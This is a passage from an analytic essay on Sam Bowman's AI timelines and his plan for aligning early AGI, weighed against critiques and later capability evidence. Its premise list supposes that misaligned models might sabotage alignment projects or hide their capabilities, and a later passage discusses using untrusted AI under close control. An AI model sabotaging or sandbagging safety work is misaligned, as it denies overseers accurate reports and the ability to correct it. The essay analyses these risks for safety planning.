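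Real abilities do not double on a fixed schedule, and Bowman had argued in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict when a particular skill would appear. This weakens any plan that sets its margins in advance, so Bowman made better forecasting one of the tasks. Well-tested forecasts of dangerous abilities would let developers base the margins on evidence and sometimes narrow them safely. Without such forecasts, it is sensible to start earlier and leave more room, though doing so is more burdensome.

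### Whether AI can finish the safety work

The plan for the middle stage relies on what Bowman calls "human-level automated researchers" to do much of the work of aligning their successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, criticized this part of the plan in a commentary that another user copied into the LessWrong comments. He compared it to the business plan of the Underpants Gnomes, cartoon characters who list collecting underpants as the first step and profit as the last, with a question mark in between. He accepted that carrying out Bowman's list would leave the world far better off, but complained that it did not explain how to solve alignment. He also doubted that an AI could be both harmless and intelligent enough to be useful, and expected outside safeguards to fail against a sufficiently capable system that people wanted to put to full use.

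The plan depends on a period when AI is good enough to do serious safety research but still weak or trustworthy enough for people to use safely. One commenter replied to Mowshowitz by pointing to early prototypes of automated research, such as the company Sakana's AI Scientist. Another answered that such demonstrations would not settle the disagreement. The second commenter has the better argument, because a system that can run experiments today may still be a poor guide to whether people can trust a much stronger one to assess its own safety.

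The period also has to last long enough. Suppose the middle stage lasts three months and AI researchers work ten times as fast as people. If AI can do all the work, those three months yield two and a half years of research. But if half of the original work is checks that only people can do, the overall speed-up is about 1.8 times, and the three months yield less than six months of research. Bowman expected human engineers' time to still limit much of the work, because he thought Anthropic would probably not trust its models with full access to its code and computing systems. Greenblatt thought companies would not accept losing so much speed, and wanted Anthropic to prepare ways of using untrusted AI in those areas under close control.

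### Security before superhuman AI

One of Greenblatt's two main objections was that Bowman's plan called for extreme security of model weights too late. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Bowman wanted early TAI to have ASL-4 security, enough to withstand "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks". He left protection against the most advanced states to ASL-5, the level he associated with broadly superhuman systems. Greenblatt expected AI to make the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive well before it became broadly superhuman, and argued that a rival government would then have an enormous incentive to steal it.

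In *The Checklist*, Bowman makes ASL-5 security a task for the middle stage, when AI is "visibly close to kicking off an intelligence explosion". He and Greenblatt therefore both wanted it before superhuman AI, but Bowman was willing to let early TAI begin with less. Greenblatt's position is stronger, given Bowman's own account of the middle stage. If that stage arrives ambiguously and may end abruptly, a company that waits for visible signs of an explosion may have too little time left to build the defences.

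Starting early is disruptive, however. Bowman regarded ASL-4 as roughly the most security that Anthropic could adopt without heavily disrupting its research and products. ASL-5 would probably involve steps such as cutting computers off from outside networks, which would severely restrict how most researchers could work. Greenblatt agreed that the disruption would be large, especially for a company that had to make these changes in a hurry.

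According to a note at the top of the LessWrong copy, Bowman would be travelling and might not answer comments, and other readers argued with Greenblatt. Much of the debate was about whether anyone could slow the move from human-level to superhuman AI. Bowman wanted Anthropic to be able to pause its own development if it could not make its systems safe. Greenblatt wanted the United States and its allies to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people for perhaps at least five years after full TAI, and to use human-level systems to help enforce the delay. A commenter named Robert doubted that the US government could organise and enforce a worldwide halt. He saw no reason to expect that to change within five years, about as long as Bowman assumed was left before TAI.

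## 2025 and 2026: automated AI research within a couple of years

Less than eight months later, in *Putting up Bumpers* (23 April 2025), Bowman gave a shorter timeline for a narrower milestone. He wrote in the full text on Anthropic's alignment blog that developers were "plausibly within a couple of years" of models that could automate much of the work of AI research and development. The essay is about aligning "early AGI", by which he means systems with human-expert ability in at least some key fields but not far beyond it.

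A couple of years from April 2025 is about spring 2027. The statement covers less than TAI, which includes every remote job, and "much of" the work leaves some of it to people. "Plausibly" is also weaker than the "probably" he had attached to TAI this decade. The statement therefore doesn't show by itself that his timelines had shortened. A footnote is better evidence that they had. In it, he says developers need to be ready for what *The Checklist* calls the second chapter, when early TAI arrives, before it starts. If that chapter begins with models that automate research, it could start in 2027, well before the end of the decade.

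### How wide is a gap of degree?

Bowman does not argue for the date directly. He comes closest in a passage on whether existing alignment methods will carry over to early AGI. He wrote that the strongest models of the day had "few or no deep, consistent limitations" that would in principle stop them from working as human-level autonomous researchers. He expected systems capable of such work to differ from existing ones more in degree than in kind.

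If he is right, developers need to improve what they already have rather than invent something new, though that could still take a long time. The best-known measure of the gap comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reported METR's early results in his newsletter, *Import AI 405*. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. For an 80% success rate, the length fell to 15 minutes.

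At that rate, two years would bring about 3.4 doublings, and models would handle tasks of about 11 hours in spring 2027. A model that can finish a day and a half of work half the time would take over a lot of programming, but few people would call it a researcher. METR extrapolated that models would handle month-long tasks around 2030. Bowman's "couple of years" was therefore earlier than the trend at the time implied.

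The trend then sped up. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places that model a year after Sonnet 3.7. The same progress would have taken about two years at the old rate. The new rate works out to a doubling every three to four months.

Success on longer software tasks still can't show that the remaining gap is only one of degree. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that current models may be able to do AI research if it advances mostly by hill climbing, meaning one small improvement after another. If it instead depends on rare creative ideas, such as the one behind neural networks, models had not yet shown that they could produce them.

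### From little time to research priorities

Bowman used the short date to argue about what safety researchers should work on. The argument has five premises:

1. Models that can automate much of AI research may arrive within a couple of years, and developers will rely on them for the first important alignment projects that AI carries out on its own.
2. Misaligned models might sabotage those projects or hide what they can do. Developers would then either lose the use of their best tools or trust them by mistake.
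3. A full science of alignment, which could predict whether a given attempt to align a model will work, "could easily take many years".
4. Developers can't count on being able to wait for it, because there is little regulation, competition is strong and the benefits of powerful AI are immense.
5. Known methods can probably reveal a dangerously misaligned early AGI before it does irreversible harm, and ordinary training can probably produce an aligned one, though not reliably on the first attempt.

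Bowman concluded that the first priority should be catching and correcting misaligned models. This would mean running half a dozen or so largely independent checks before and after release, and retraining the model whenever a check found a serious problem. He expected developers' understanding of alignment to resemble today's machine-learning engineering more than aerospace engineering, and called this "humbling and disconcerting".

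The argument depends more on whether the models arrive before the science does than on the exact date. If the science needs ten years, Bowman's conclusion follows whether the models take two years or five. The date matters more for medium-length projects. A three-year study of how misalignment develops would be worth starting if the models were five years away, but it would finish too late if they were two years away.

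The claim that developers won't wait was reasonable in April 2025, but later events have complicated it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed what it could do. So governments can make developers wait. But these delays lasted weeks, while the science might take years, and holding back a product doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the model in its own research.

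Bowman's plan may take more time than his premises allow. He accepts that aligning a human-expert-level model could be "enormously slow and expensive", because each correction could mean discarding much of a costly training run. He says the plan would then work only if competitors and regulators leave developers enough time. He may still be right that it is the most efficient approach available, which would justify choosing it over a slower programme, but efficiency alone is no reason to expect it to succeed.

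### Planning for a range of dates

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues against planning around any one date, because informed people disagree too much and many individual forecasts are very wide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those with short timelines, gave a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work, with an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord uses a much more demanding milestone than Bowman's: AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median for it is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away.

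Slow projects look better if the range of possible AI timelines is wide. Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He applies similar reasoning to founding research fields and doing foundational research, the kind of work Bowman puts second.

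A commenter on Ord's essay agreed with many of its points but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research in under two and a half years and a 50% chance in under five, which would roughly halve the value of a five-year project. The commenter also argued that early arrival is more dangerous, so preparing for it does more good, and that a world that has changed little is easier to plan for. Work aimed at early arrival should also remain useful if AI takes longer.

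Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates two questions conflated in this exchange: how likely each date is, and how much a given effort would achieve if that date were right, which it calls leverage. Suppose there is a 25% chance of early arrival, and work for one case is useless in the other. An hour spent on the early case is then the better choice only if it would achieve more than three times as much in that case as an hour spent on the late case would achieve in its own. At even odds, it only has to achieve more. If half the value of early-case work carries over to the late case, the threshold at 25% falls from three times to 1.2 times.

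Nobody has measured these ratios, but Bowman's proposal does better in this calculation than most short-term plans would, because a good test for misalignment would still be useful in 2035. Ord told Wiblin that work on short timelines has special advantages, and asked for a balanced portfolio. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much effort should go to short-timeline work. A company that trains the strongest models is well placed to test them, while a university group without access to those models may contribute more through slower research.

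Clark raised a different concern in *Import AI 405*, that people would regret some policies if powerful AI came late. He thought independent testing, better economic monitoring and investment in chips and electricity would help whether it came in 2030 or 2040. Extreme security at AI companies, compulsory testing before release and dramatic public demonstrations of misuse could provoke a backlash if the danger did not appear when expected. But he thought the safer measures would almost certainly be inadequate if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

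By Clark's test, building ways to catch misaligned models is a fairly mild bet. But if the whole field followed Bowman's advice and early AGI took until 2040, researchers would regret the other work they had neglected. They would have spent fifteen years improving their tests without learning why some models go wrong.

### Anthropic's bolder forecast

Bowman's estimate is easy to confuse with a forecast that his employer, Anthropic, sent to the US government a month earlier. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes it: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds in a fuller description that millions of copies could each work at ten to a hundred times human speed.

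The dates nearly coincide, but Anthropic's milestone is far more demanding than automating much of AI research, and Anthropic's "expect" is stronger than Bowman's "plausibly". Bowman also ended his essay by saying that its opinions were his own.

Redwood Research put the chance of Anthropic's forecast coming true at about 6%. Its critique, from autumn 2025, first made the forecast testable. Powerful AI should be able to do all or virtually all AI research without human help, along with most other remote scientific and white-collar work. If AI obviously could do none of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed. Anthropic had published few predictions for the period in between, so Redwood Research worked backwards from March 2027 to see what would have to happen first:

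| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | not given here | All or virtually all research engineering |
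| February 2027 | not given here | All or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | not given here | Powerful AI |

METR's trend implied much slower progress. On tasks with easily checked answers, models would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Redwood Research expected models to do worse on ordinary engineering inside a company. It thought developers would probably need a breakthrough of a kind that happens about once a decade to reach powerful AI on Anthropic's schedule.

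One reader of the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* objected that the doubling time had fallen to about three and a half months, and the 12-hour result in early 2026 supported the objection. In the later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Backlist's *Jack Clark's case for AI automating AI research by 2028* (2026) reports that Clark gave a 60% chance of a similar milestone by the same date, a leading model that could train its own successor without help.

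The 6% figure does not settle whether Bowman is right, because the same critique includes a forecast that by early 2027 AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering and complete most tasks that take an engineer a full day. Someone could fairly describe that as automating much of the work, but others could disagree, because AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up by much. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic employees had reported a gain of only 20–40% from Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a time when AI was probably writing most of the company's code.

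### What Bowman has said since

On 22 May 2025, a month after the essay, Bowman wrote in an X thread about testing Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic's methods for checking a model's alignment were "not nearly as strong or as precise" as the company would need "in the coming couple of years". This is the same period as before, though he named no milestone.

Bowman does not appear to have published a new date or probability since then. The closest he has come is signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list (2026) includes Sam Bowman of Anthropic near the top.

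By signing, Bowman showed that he took rapid acceleration seriously enough to want a means of slowing it. His timeline is not clear from the statement, which has no dates and attributes to the leading companies the belief that automated research "could be" close. People with quite different expectations signed it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, while Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI in three to ten. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think progress was dangerously fast yet, but wanted the option of slowing down.

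Some of Bowman's colleagues described how far automation had gone. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Claude, wrote that models were taking on more of the work every month, including the design and analysis of experiments. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier but now gave Claude high-level instructions instead. In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers had to slow down. Like Anthropic's official forecast, these accounts are not Bowman's own forecasts.

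### How far automation had come in 2026

The clearest evidence that AI had taken over part of the research comes from software. In May 2026 Clark judged that AI could now automate a major component of AI research and development, because people increasingly used it to test and check code as well as write it. This is close to what Bowman had called plausible about a year earlier, but Clark also works at Anthropic, so his judgment is not independent confirmation.

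Anthropic thought that, if the trend in task length held, models could do tasks that take a skilled person days by some point in 2026, and tasks that take weeks by some point in 2027. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time at programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results were easy and cheap to check and the work needed few new ideas.

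Both conditions matter a great deal to Bowman's plan. Alignment research often has no quick test of whether an answer is right, so a model that can build a huge program may be much less useful for deciding whether its successor is safe. Ord also told Wiblin that models had become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, so their answers might be getting vaguer and harder to refute rather than more accurate. A developer who handed alignment research to such a model would still need people who could judge the results.

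By December 2026, a few months before Bowman's "couple of years" ran out, his estimate had held up well for software engineering. Joseph's account suggests that models were also taking over some of the design and analysis of experiments, but it is one insider's description and doesn't measure the quality of that work.

Some people who follow the field closely were still surprised by its speed. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer with three years' experience evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace a shock. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, reported being surprised every few months despite repeatedly updating predictions. These comments are weaker evidence of this pattern than Steinhardt's contest, because people who sign a statement about controlling the pace of AI are more likely than others to find that pace alarming.
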